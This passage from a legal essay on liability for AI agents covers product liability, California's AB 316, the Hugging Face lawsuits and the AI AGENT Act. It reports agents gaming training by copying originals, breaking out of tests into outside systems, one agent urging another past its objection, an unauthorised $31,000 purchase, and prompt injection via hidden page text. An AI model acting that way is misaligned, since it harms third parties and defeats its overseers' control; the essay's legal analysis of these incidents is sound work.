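The Australian government would have more trouble proving foreseeability, because OpenAI had less reason to expect hacking from an agent that was reading about medical spending. It would also struggle to show much loss if the agent took only unpublished statistics.

An ordinary user is even harder to fault. Suppose a patient asks a commercial AI agent to compare what local hospitals charge, and it breaks into a hospital's billing system. The patient had no reason to expect the break-in and no way to prevent it. The agent's provider, however, may have seen similar behaviour in testing. After the incidents of 2026, any large AI company would find it difficult to say that it had not heard of the risk.

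### Was the model defective?

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. In the United States, a seller can be strictly liable for harm from a product that departs from its intended design. It can also be liable for harm from an unreasonably dangerous design or a missing warning. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a companion chatbot.

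OpenAI's investigation found that, during a training run that fed into the research model, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software but instead exploited a flaw to access the original, copied it and received a high score. This tendency to cheat looks like a defect. If a company sold a model with it, a claimant could argue that the defect already existed at the time of sale.

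However, product liability applies to companies that put products on the market, and OpenAI's research model was for internal use only. The rule therefore leaves out some of the most dangerous systems, since labs test new models before they add all the safeguards and sell them.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, ends the dispute over whether software is a product by defining it as one, including AI systems that run on the provider's servers. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to learn or acquire new features after release. A manufacturer generally cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect appeared after release if the defect came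 from an update within the manufacturer's control.

The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. It must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. These rules may matter more than the definition of a product to someone injured by an AI agent, because only the provider can inspect the agent's inner workings.

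But the directive compensates only human beings, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. It does not cover property or data that people use only for work. If a family's AI agent wipes a neighbour's holiday photos from a shared album, the neighbour may have a claim. A consumer whose agent orders a thousand lamps has no claim under the directive, because the loss is financial. Hugging Face would not qualify either, because it is a company, its servers are for business, and OpenAI never placed the research model on the market. The European Commission proposed a second directive to help people bring fault-based claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

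### California's rule against blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law, AB 316, is section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing access to them. LASST cites AB 316 to counter the possible defense that the agents, not OpenAI, accessed the systems. It wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents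 hacking again* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

AB 316 may help LASST less than it hopes. The law removes a defence, but a defendant needs a defence only once the claimant has proved its case, and LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted *knowingly*. When OpenAI replies that nobody there knew about Hugging Face, it is denying part of the claim, not blaming the AI's autonomy. The law also leaves defendants free to bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were running out of control, but OpenAI could have known that without knowing where the agents had gone.

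A second difficulty is that AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents did not break into LASST's computers. The right to sue under California's computer crime law also belongs to the owner or lessee of the computer or data. A suit by Hugging Face would avoid both problems.

AB 316 is more useful in negligence cases. Without it, a company might argue that the agent's unexpected choice broke the causal chain between the company's carelessness and the harm, as a stranger's deliberate crime sometimes does. The law lets the court go straight to what the company did and could have foreseen, which is a modest gain for claimants. Yao describes the law as a shift away from treating an AI's autonomy as an excuse, but adds that it leaves open how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the design.

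Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the state's own lawsuit on 16 November 2026. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without proper containment. It also alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by telling the public that it tested its models under strict control when it did not. Both claims are about what OpenAI's managers did and said, so the state does not have to prove that the agents had a mental state or that an employee intended the break-in.

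The state says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint also covers incidents at a German website, the Wikimedia Foundation and a widely used software repository. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found. OpenAI also pointed to its technical report, an independent report and stronger safeguards. Other labs' models have hacked real systems during tests, which may persuade a legislature to regulate all the labs but also makes the danger look more foreseeable.

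Bonta is asking for an injunction, repayment of money and a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total up to $200,000 for each defendant, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted every person whom a misleading statement reached, the total could be enormous. The injunction may matter more than the money, since a judge could use it to set conditions for future tests.

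Other states are investigating. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a group of 15 states that want answers from the company. The states may not get them easily, since Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

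### New categories or small repairs

Yao proposes sorting cases by how the human and the AI agent worked together. In *pure tool use*, the human controls each step, as with a calculator, and the ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply. In *collaborative planning*, one side sets the goal and the other plans or carries out the steps. Courts could borrow from the law on independent contractors, professional malpractice and careless advice. In *autonomous drift*, the agent changes its own aims or takes new steps without checking with the human. Yao compares this to an employee who goes off on a "frolic", for which an employer is not liable, and suggests strict product liability instead.

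One of Yao's examples shows how hard it can be to draw the line. In early 2026 Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay about $31,000 for a corporate sponsorship. Sponsorship is one way to get the access he wanted, but Yao would ask whether such a large payment was part of the plan he and the agent shared, or a step the agent chose and never showed him. To find out, a court would read the log of their exchanges.

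In the Hugging Face logs, one agent wrote that its task had been the original exploit challenge and that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". This is unusually clear evidence of drift. But classifying the intrusion as drift achieves little here, because the main purpose of that classification is to move responsibility from the user to the developer, and OpenAI was both. Strict product liability, which is supposed to apply instead, does not cover a model that nobody sold. The logs also belonged to the defendant, so a court would see them only if OpenAI kept them and handed them over.

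Yao's categories should work better for commercial products, where a user and a provider blame each other. Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers, which requires an agent to check its limits, show how sure it is, confirm important steps with the user and keep records. A provider whose agent could spend $31,000 overnight without asking would not meet this standard.

Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven thinks less needs to change. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch argues that tort law needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul. Herbosch criticises "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. Problems in proving what caused an injury resemble those that courts already face in medical malpractice cases, where the patient may already have been ill. Herbosch would also treat flawed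 training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable for it.

The Hugging Face case supports much of this. The worst obstacles to a negligence claim would exist even without AI. A company that carelessly let an ordinary computer virus escape from its laboratory would benefit from the same rule on financial loss, and it would not have sold the virus to anyone either. Herbosch's proposal is about training data, and the trouble here seems to have come partly from what the training rewarded and not from bad data, but a court could extend the proposal to cover that.

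Vicarious liability is the exception, because there the result does depend on the worker being software, and no finding about foreseeability changes that. A legislature could close the gap with one sentence making a company liable for its AI agent's act whenever it would have been liable for the same act by a human employee. Whether it should do so depends on how much the law should rely on AI agents themselves to behave well, as it relies on employees.

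### Asking a machine to cheat

A human employee can refuse to break the law, and many dishonest schemes fail because someone will not go along with them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, that tested whether machines offer the same protection.

In the basic experiment, participants saw a series of die rolls and reported the numbers. Higher numbers earned them more money, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had to leave the reporting to a program, which they instructed in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 3, report 3". They could choose a set of honest or dishonest examples for the program to learn from. Or they could set a dial somewhere between maximising accuracy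 and maximising profit.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% with explicit rules, about half with training examples, and only 12–16% with the dial. The less precisely people had to describe the lie, the more willing they were to let it happen. Letting people choose whether to delegate did not remove the effect.

In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or an AI model to carry out. Some studies used the die and others used a game about reporting income for tax. Participants did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people. But when the instructions called for complete dishonesty, the AI models carried them out in roughly 60–95% of cases, compared with roughly 25–40% for human agents.

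The researchers then added warnings to the models' instructions. General reminders about ethics had little effect. An explicit ban on misreporting in that task worked best, especially when it appeared alongside the user's own request, but most models still cheated sometimes. A provider can write such a ban for a game with one obvious way to cheat, but not for every dishonest thing a user might want from a general-purpose agent.

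The stakes in these games were small, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well refuse more often. The results about people depend less on the model. Someone who sets a dial to "profit" has not asked anyone to lie and may not feel like a liar, and is also harder to convict. A taxpayer who tells an agent to "report half my income" has left evidence of fraud, but one who says "get my tax bill as low as you can" and signs the return without reading it can say that the false figures were a surprise.

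Some scholars want developers to build AI agents that refuse to break the law. The experiments suggest this would be valuable, because many people will ask for dishonest work and an agent has replaced the human who might have refused. But an agent can refuse an illegal order only if someone gives one. The dial contains no illegal order, and OpenAI never told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

One agent in that incident objected and paused. It reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", since its task was to exploit the test target and not an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and gave it six minutes. A human tester could have called a manager, and would have had to consider the risk of damaging their career and perhaps getting a criminal record. For the software, the more dependable safeguard would have been a test environment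 it could not leave, or someone watching who could stop the test.

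## A statutory right to use an agent: the AI AGENT Act

On 21 July 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which would give people a right to use an AI agent of their choice on large online platforms such as Amazon. The bill would also require the agent to act in the user's interest. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) calls it the first federal bill to deal with the power of AI agents.

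Warner worries mainly that the biggest platforms will decide which agents people can use. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), they could restrict competing agents or steer users towards their own products. This may already affect many shoppers. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* cites a 2025 Morgan Stanley estimate that 23% of Americans had bought something using AI in a 30-day period.

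Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, traces the idea of forcing a network to accept other companies' products to the *Carterfone* decision of 1968, in which the Federal Communications Commission made telephone monopolies let customers attach devices made by others to their lines. An AI agent, unlike a telephone, can spend its user's money, so the bill combines the right of access with duties for the agent.

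### From draft to bill

Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June and introduced the bill 22 days later, probably with few changes. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists the same page count (25) and the same federal statutes as the draft. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the bill, S. 5051, as working the same way as the draft. Some details may differ, since the draft put at least one undecided number in square brackets.

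Warner introduced the bill alone, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. There is no sign that the committee has acted on it. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, blocked Warner's separate AI safety bill on 29 September (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Both chambers are very unlikely to pass the AI AGENT Act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If they don't, the bill will lapse and a senator would have to introduce it again.

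### How the right would work

The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) uses the term "custodial user agent" for software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on the user's behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". For example, a user might authorise an agent to buy household goods on Amazon for up to $100 a month, and cancel that authority at any time. This authorisation is more formal than agency law requires, since an employer can give an assistant authority in a phone call. But the draft does not specify how narrow the scope must be, so "manage my travel bookings" might be narrow enough.

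The right applies to platforms that offer consumers communications, retail or information services, which include social media, shopping, personal finance and AI. A platform is covered only if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. A popular chatbot could therefore count as a platform and have to admit its competitors' agents.

On these platforms, the agent may manage the user's purchases, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user", with no more access than the user has. Amazon's current terms, which bar agents from customers' accounts, would conflict with this right.

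The bill would require each platform to maintain a separate entrance for agents. If the platform's own agent can work with its site, it would have to offer competing agents an equivalent connection. Comet instead clicks inside the customer's browser, and Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not deal with agents that control a user's browser. Since the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity, providers may prefer the browser, which requires no registration. But Amazon may block agents that use the browser, while under the bill it would need a permitted reason to stop a registered agent from using the separate entrance.

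Before using that entrance, a provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The draft counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so a hobbyist with an agent on a home computer would have to register too. The FTC can let providers register by attesting that they comply. The FTC or an independent certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't make the agent wait for the result, so an untrustworthy agent could apparently handle people's accounts for months before anyone checked it.

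The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would have 180 days from the law's enactment to identify open technical standards, or write model standards where none exist. The standards should let a platform verify who runs an agent, what its user has authorised and whether the user has since cancelled that authority. This resembles the digital credential proposed in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. The timetable is flawed because platforms would have to give competing providers full documentation of their interfaces within 120 days, two months before NIST's deadline.

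### Duties that no contract can remove

The agent's duties largely follow those of a human agent. It must not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position. It must protect the user's data, use it only as needed for the service, and never sell it or use it for advertising or profiling. It must keep real-time records of what it does and show them to the user on request.

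The draft also includes a version of the maxim that a delegate may not delegate. An agent may not pass its authority to another company's agent or AI system without the user's "express, specific, and revocable" authorisation, and the recipient takes on the same duties. This could cause trouble for a start-up that rents its AI model from another company. If that model chooses the user's hotel, the start-up has arguably passed on some of the user's authority and would need specific permission.

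A provider cannot remove these duties through its terms of service, even if the user agrees. Agency law is more flexible because it lets an informed principal consent to a conflict of interest. Few people read the terms of an app, so the stricter rule makes sense here.

In another respect, the draft is more lenient than agency law. A human agent may not keep a secret commission even if it costs the principal nothing, but the draft prohibits a benefit only if it comes at the user's expense. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* suggests that providers might earn money from affiliate links, which pay a commission on sales, as long as the agent does not put the user's interests below its own.

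The draft places most of these duties on the software, although software cannot pay a fine or earn a commission. A court would presumably read "benefit the custodial user agent" as including a benefit to the provider. The provider itself must take reasonable measures to ensure that its agents comply. One provision lets the FTC deregister a provider whose agent has violated the duties, which suggests that one violation is enough. But another attributes an agent's violations to the provider only if they form "a pattern or practice". Congress would need to resolve this conflict, because otherwise an agent's first disloyal purchase might have no consequences for anyone.

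### "Book a good hotel in New York"

Davis Wright Tremaine uses this request to show how an agent could book something much more expensive than the user expected. Suppose a traveller gives the request to a registered agent that uses a travel site with 60 million American customers. The site must admit the agent, even if the site has its own booking assistant.

The agent finds two equally good hotels, one at $240 a night and one at $310. The more expensive hotel pays the agent's provider a commission, and the agent books it for that reason. This breaches the duty of loyalty, even though the traveller accepted the provider's terms. If the $240 hotel had paid the commission instead, the agent could have booked it without breaching that duty.

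The breach is harder to prove if the $310 hotel is also closer to the theatres. Goodman notes that shoppers weigh price and quality against considerations such as status and ethics, and an agent may have to guess what matters to a particular person. It may be hard to tell a wrong guess from favouritism. The records would show that the agent had seen the cheaper hotel, but not necessarily why it chose the other one. The FTC would learn more by comparing thousands of bookings, because an agent that guesses badly is unlikely to keep choosing hotels that pay commission.

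Now suppose no hotel pays a commission, but the agent takes "good" to mean luxurious and books three non-refundable nights at $900 each. The traveller had expected to pay about $300 a night. The agent has probably gone against the traveller's reasonable expectations, but the bill has no rule on whether the booking binds the traveller. That depends on the contract rules on attribution, under which a user is normally bound, and on the law of mistake.

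If the booking stands, the traveller owes $2,700 and will want the provider to cover the extra $1,800. The draft lets users complain to the FTC but does not give them a right to sue. The FTC could fine the provider, counting each affected user as a separate violation, and in such cases it can also ask a court to order refunds. It is unlikely to do so for one traveller. The traveller could sue the provider under state law and argue that the federal duties show what a careful provider should do, but a state court might not agree.

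A booking is even harder to judge when a seller has manipulated the agent. Suppose a hotel hides a line of text on its page telling AI agents that every other hotel in the city is full, and the agent books a room there because of it. An ordinarily prudent person would never have seen the text, so the draft's standard of care gives little guidance on whether the agent was careless. Unlike the European Law Institute's model rules, the draft also has no rule against misleading an agent, though the hotel may have broken other laws on deception. Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to tailor their pages to influence agents, and thinks it will be hard to tell legitimate persuasion from interference.

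The draft leaves these losses to a working group of federal agencies, which would develop proposals for preventing harm from agents' actions "as a result of fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". But the draft mentions only harm to businesses and the government, so the group would not have to consider harm to the traveller.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wants to deal with liability in a separate bill. In September 2026 he announced plans to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Such a law might help a company whose computers an agent attacked, but it would rarely help the traveller, because misunderstanding "good" is not reckless. At a hearing that Hawley chaired, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, which would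 remove the need to prove recklessness. Ohm also thought courts could adapt existing state tort law to AI.

### Objections and replies

The Hugging Face attack made the security objection more obvious. Davis Wright Tremaine asks to what extent compulsory access would give attackers more ways into a platform. Amazon raised a similar concern about Comet.

Warner's office replies that platforms could still protect themselves. A platform may shut out an agent if its provider has not registered, if the user has withdrawn consent, or if the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or other malicious activity. It must also set its own security and privacy standards, in line with industry practice, and may refuse agents that do not meet them. The provider gets an explanation and, in the draft, 14 days to fix the problem, but the platform can keep the agent out during that time. The provider can appeal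 to the FTC, which may overrule the platform if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported by the information the platform submitted.

This is a reasonable answer on security, but it gives platforms considerable power over their competitors. Amazon could write standards that its own agent meets but competing agents would struggle to meet. The draft permits only standards reasonably necessary to address a threat, and Amazon would have to publish them and report each refusal. But a start-up that appealed a refusal might still run out of money before it won.

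Agents can also be expensive to serve. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. The bill would therefore let platforms set reasonable limits on traffic and charge providers whose agents exceed them, as long as the fee is proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. Those fees would not replace lost advertising income. Davis Wright Tremaine says loyal agents might ignore advertisements and impulse offers, a major source of income for online businesses. Supporters would probably count that as a benefit, but platforms might make up for it by raising prices or the fees they charge sellers.

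Goodman doubts that the technology is ready. The bill depends on reliable records of what an agent did and why, a way to cancel its authority quickly, and better security than the best systems now have. An agent's written reasoning is too unreliable to show why it acted, and when several agents work together, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. Goodman thinks the bill could still work, because a legal requirement can push companies to develop what is missing, provided that the government has the capacity to set and enforce standards.

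Some of the bill's requirements are easier to meet than others. A travel site can already stop accepting a cancelled credential, and it can record that an agent viewed two hotels and booked one. These records would settle many disputes about what an agent did. Congress could require them first and wait for better technology before relying on an agent's account of its reasons.

The official registry also raises a political problem. Goodman points to *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. An FTC under closer presidential control would decide which companies may offer agents on the country's largest platforms. A president could press it to deregister a company that had offended the White House, or to overlook the faults of a friendly one.

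Warner's office argues that a registry would keep out malicious apps posing as helpful ones. It cites "This Is Your Digital Life", a quiz app that collected Facebook data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The independent certification bodies offer some protection against political pressure, because the FTC must presume that a provider they certify complies with the duties unless there is evidence to the contrary. But the FTC chooses which bodies to recognise. A right for providers to appeal to a court before losing their registration would be a better safeguard, but the draft does not expressly include one.

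### Beyond the large platforms

The bill would create a right to delegate, but only on large platforms. Some scholars propose a similar right for every kind of access. Under the bill, a small New York hotel with its own booking page may turn the traveller's agent away. The agent's duties probably still apply there, because the draft does not limit them to what the agent does on large platforms. But an agent that deals only with small hotels is not a custodial user agent, so it has none of these duties.

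An agent that disguises itself as a human visitor might also escape the duties, because the definition requires an agent to act in a "transparent" manner. That would be a strange result, since a user has more to fear from a provider that hides its agent than from one that registers it. Congress could fix this by applying the duties to anyone who offers to act for a user online and keeping registration only as a condition of access.

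The bill does not cover most other disputes about AI agents. Moffatt and the applicants in the Workday case were dealing with somebody else's software. The bill lets an agent do only what its user could do, so a patient cannot use it to have an AI renew a prescription. The bill also has no rule on when a program may exercise an official's powers. Goodman sees it as a commercial measure that leaves platforms free to favour themselves outside trade, for instance in choosing which posts to promote.

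Singapore's approach is broader but weaker. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents. It advises them to limit in advance what an agent can do and which data and tools it can reach, to make particular people accountable for the agent, and to test and monitor it. It also recommends requiring human approval for important steps, such as irreversible ones, and giving users clear information.

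The guidance is not limited to large platforms, so a travel company and a hospital that screens nurses with an AI agent could both follow it. In the New York example, the guidance could prevent the loss, because a provider that followed it would have its agent ask the traveller before paying $2,700 for a non-refundable room. Warner's draft does not expressly require confirmation, even for a purchase of that size.

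But Singapore's guidance does not give anyone a right to use an agent on a platform, or determine who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If the traveller asked a Singapore court to cancel the booking because the agent had misunderstood the request, the court would probably start with *Quoine*, whose test of what the programmer knew fits AI agents poorly.

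## General principles that have been proposed

The AI AGENT Act is mostly about large platforms. A general principle would also have to work for a rejected job applicant, a taxpayer who received a misleading letter and a company whose servers an agent attacked. Scholars have made at least seven proposals that could serve as a general principle. Few of these scholars were considering all these situations, so a proposal that fails in one case may still be sound in the field its author was writing about.

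### A tool, and a user who answers for it

The simplest proposal is that an AI agent is a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for what it does. Deborah DeMott, the sole Reporter (lead drafter) of the *Restatement*, defends this view. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik 2026) reviews her forthcoming article on the subject. DeMott calls agentic AI "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". She says it is not the legal agent of either, because software cannot agree to act for anyone or pay for losses, however complex it becomes. She also warns against borrowing parts of agency law as an analogy, because the terms lose their meaning outside the rules that define them.

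UNCITRAL's Model Law and the American statute on electronic contracts both rest on this view. It leads to the same result that Rivers reached against Air Canada, and the Ninth Circuit relied on it when it called Comet's assistant a tool. Judges who apply it also don't need a theory of machine minds.

DeMott nonetheless thinks that two parts of agency law could be useful. One is apparent authority, which could provide "anchor points for liability" when a business presents a tool to outsiders who cannot see its instructions. Mik objects that the doctrine adds nothing if the software is a tool, because its user is liable anyway. Mik also objects that apparent authority requires the outsider to perceive both a principal and an agent, while a customer who deals with Amazon's own shopping bot probably sees only Amazon. The doctrine is even harder to apply if the software works in the background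 or deals with another AI agent.

These are good objections to using apparent authority to make users liable, but it could still limit their liability. The outsider's belief has to be reasonable, and nobody could reasonably believe that a car dealer had authorised its chatbot to sell a new car for a dollar. The customer would get the car if users were simply bound by whatever their tools did. A wholesaler that received a plausible order for 200 lamps would still be protected under this limit. UNCITRAL reached a similar result through Article 8, which is optional, so apparent authority might help courts in countries that omit it.

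The other doctrine is imputed knowledge, under which the law treats a principal as knowing whatever the agent knows that is material to the agent's duties. DeMott mainly presents this as a problem with treating AI agents as legal agents, but adds that it could "simplify litigation", since nobody would have to prove what the user personally knew. Mik worries that users would then count as knowing everything the AI knows. Much of that "knowledge" is in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and is hard to extract.

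Suppose an AI agent reads 400 pages about a house for a buyer, and one page mentions a leaking roof. It seems fair to treat the buyer as knowing about the roof, as the law generally would if the buyer's lawyer had read that page. It would be unfair to treat the buyer as knowing every fact about the neighbourhood that the model learned in training. A court could limit this rule to material the agent handled for the task, which its records would show.

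The tool view is weakest when someone hijacks the agent. If a criminal hides instructions on a web page, and a user's agent follows them and defrauds a stranger, holding the user liable would make one victim compensate another. Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland agrees with DeMott that AI agents are not legal agents, but he concludes that the companies that develop or deploy a hacked system are ordinarily liable only if their own conduct contributed to the risk, for example through poor security (abstract in *McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). The hacker's crime can also make it harder to prove what caused the loss. The stranger may therefore get nothing, and McCullagh suggests that legislators consider strict liability or compulsory insurance.

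A defender of the tool view could reply that the law treats cars as tools and still divides responsibility for accidents among drivers, manufacturers and insurers. This is true, but it means the rule that the user is responsible is only a presumption, and most of the difficult decisions remain after applying it.

### Adapting agency law

Other scholars would adapt the law of human agents to software. Their best argument is that an AI agent, unlike an ordinary tool, might be disloyal to its user by favouring sellers who pay its manufacturer. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) calls the companies that design, build and market AI agents "shadow principals", and says they have "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over an agent that is supposed to be acting for its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025) had already used the term more broadly, to include platforms and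 advertisers, in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*.

The Regulatory Review explains that a developer can make a shopping agent prefer certain retailers through a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user never sees. Lee argues that agency law has no category for such a developer, so courts have no clear basis for imposing duties on it. She proposes reworking existing duties, such as loyalty, to take these "shadow principals" into account. This would work well when an agent buys at $450 instead of $425 because its provider has a deal with the seller. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the user in that case may have little to rely on except the provider's terms of service.

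*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) also draws on agency law, but as a source of ideas rather than as law that applies directly to software. Kolt finds problems with all three of the usual ways of controlling a human agent.

The first is incentives. A company can pay its manager in shares, but money does not motivate software. Engineers could perhaps build an agent whose goals included having resources of its own, but Kolt cites the scholar Matthew Oliver's warning that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Also, the problem is often a lack of competence rather than motivation, as when a customer service agent misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation.

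Monitoring is difficult because people cannot follow an agent that works much faster than they do, and checking every step would defeat the purpose of using one. A second AI agent could watch the first, but the second could fail in the same ways, and people who trusted it might pay less attention. Even perfect monitoring can only detect a problem, and someone still has to fix it.

Enforcement is weak because the usual penalties have little effect on software. It may also be impractical for a business to switch off an agent that runs something important, and an agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

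Kolt's most important warning is against applying agency law too simply. A principal's liability for an agent's torts depends on how much control the principal has, so principals are usually less liable for more independent agents. Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, points out that companies could therefore "avoid liability by failing to control" their AI programs. That result is not inevitable, since in the Workday case the employers' apparent lack of control counted in favour of holding Workday liable. Kolt would place liability on those best able to prevent the harm and who have the resources to put it right. A court could consider who had seen the results of safety tests and who could change the agent's design. In most consumer cases, this would favour holding the provider liable.

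Cheong and colleagues object that agency law assumes one principal and one agent. They list the many companies that can shape an AI agent, including those that train the model, host it, build the application and supply its tools, and argue that none fits the role of legal agent. Lee could reply that this is a reason to redesign the rules. But a legislature can impose a duty of loyalty without the analogy to agency law. Warner's bill does so without making software a legal agent, which also avoids the loose borrowing that worries DeMott.

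The approach helps least in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI was both user and provider, so there was no divided loyalty to expose, and the victim was a third party. Agency law protects third parties mainly through vicarious liability, which requires a wrongdoer who can owe a legal duty.

### A right to delegate

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people who are entitled to use an online service may ordinarily use it through an AI agent, as long as the agent identifies itself. The service may restrict the agent only as far as a concrete risk requires. Stated generally, the principle is that people may have an agent do what they are entitled to do themselves.

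Some writers argue that a user who sends an agent claims no new right. They compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient. The relative exercises the patient's authority, so blocking the relative blocks the patient. They also compare the agent to a browser, and argue that a website should not make access depend on which browser or agent the customer prefers.

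Pattison and colleagues propose that platforms should have to disclose which agents they block and why, and that agents should have to identify themselves and the people who authorised them. On sites that humans can visit anonymously, an agent would only have to show that somebody had authorised it. Any restriction would have to serve its stated aim, be the mildest one that works, and do more good than harm. Acceptable reasons would include server load, fraud and the privacy of other people. A support group could limit its forum to humans, but a platform could not block agents to protect its market position. Pattison and colleagues also doubt that lost advertising income is a good reason, since the law lets people use ad blockers.

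Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is clearer under this proposal than under the CFAA, because the proposal does not depend on which computer sends the request. Both companies are open to criticism under it. Perplexity's Comet presented itself as Chrome, which breaks the rule on transparency. Amazon bars even agents that identify themselves from customers' accounts, which is hard to defend as the mildest restriction that works.

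Platforms worry about the cost of agent traffic. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human would. The proposal lets platforms restrict agents for that reason, and it does not protect programs that scrape websites for AI training data. By one estimate, these scrapers produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025. The proposal would also allow Wikipedia's ban on TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that began editing and creating articles in March 2026. Volunteers who review articles can manage one such agent, but hundreds could overwhelm them.

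A more basic objection is that Amazon owns its computers. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. Pattison and colleagues reply that they want to change the law, and that the law already protects other software that stands between a user and a website, such as screen readers. They add that under existing law, if a platform advertises full access but secretly slows down its customers' agents, the FTC might be able to treat that as deceiving consumers.

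The proposal is less convincing about human helpers. It would let a website stop customers from sharing access with other people, because a friend who borrows an account gets something they would otherwise have to pay for, whereas an AI agent gains nothing. That is true of the software, but its provider may earn subscription fees or commissions from the same visit. A personal shopper who buys a kettle for a client isn't getting anything free from Amazon either. The proposal therefore needs a better reason for giving software more freedom than it gives human assistants.

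The general version also fails because a person may be entitled to vote or swear an affidavit but cannot have an agent do either. Pattison and colleagues were writing about online services and do not claim that their principle covers such acts. Anyone who wants to extend it to everything a person may do will need a separate list of exceptions.

### Judging conduct without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose judging the use of AI by objective standards, because software has no intentions of its own. If liability depended on intention, people could avoid it by having software act for them.

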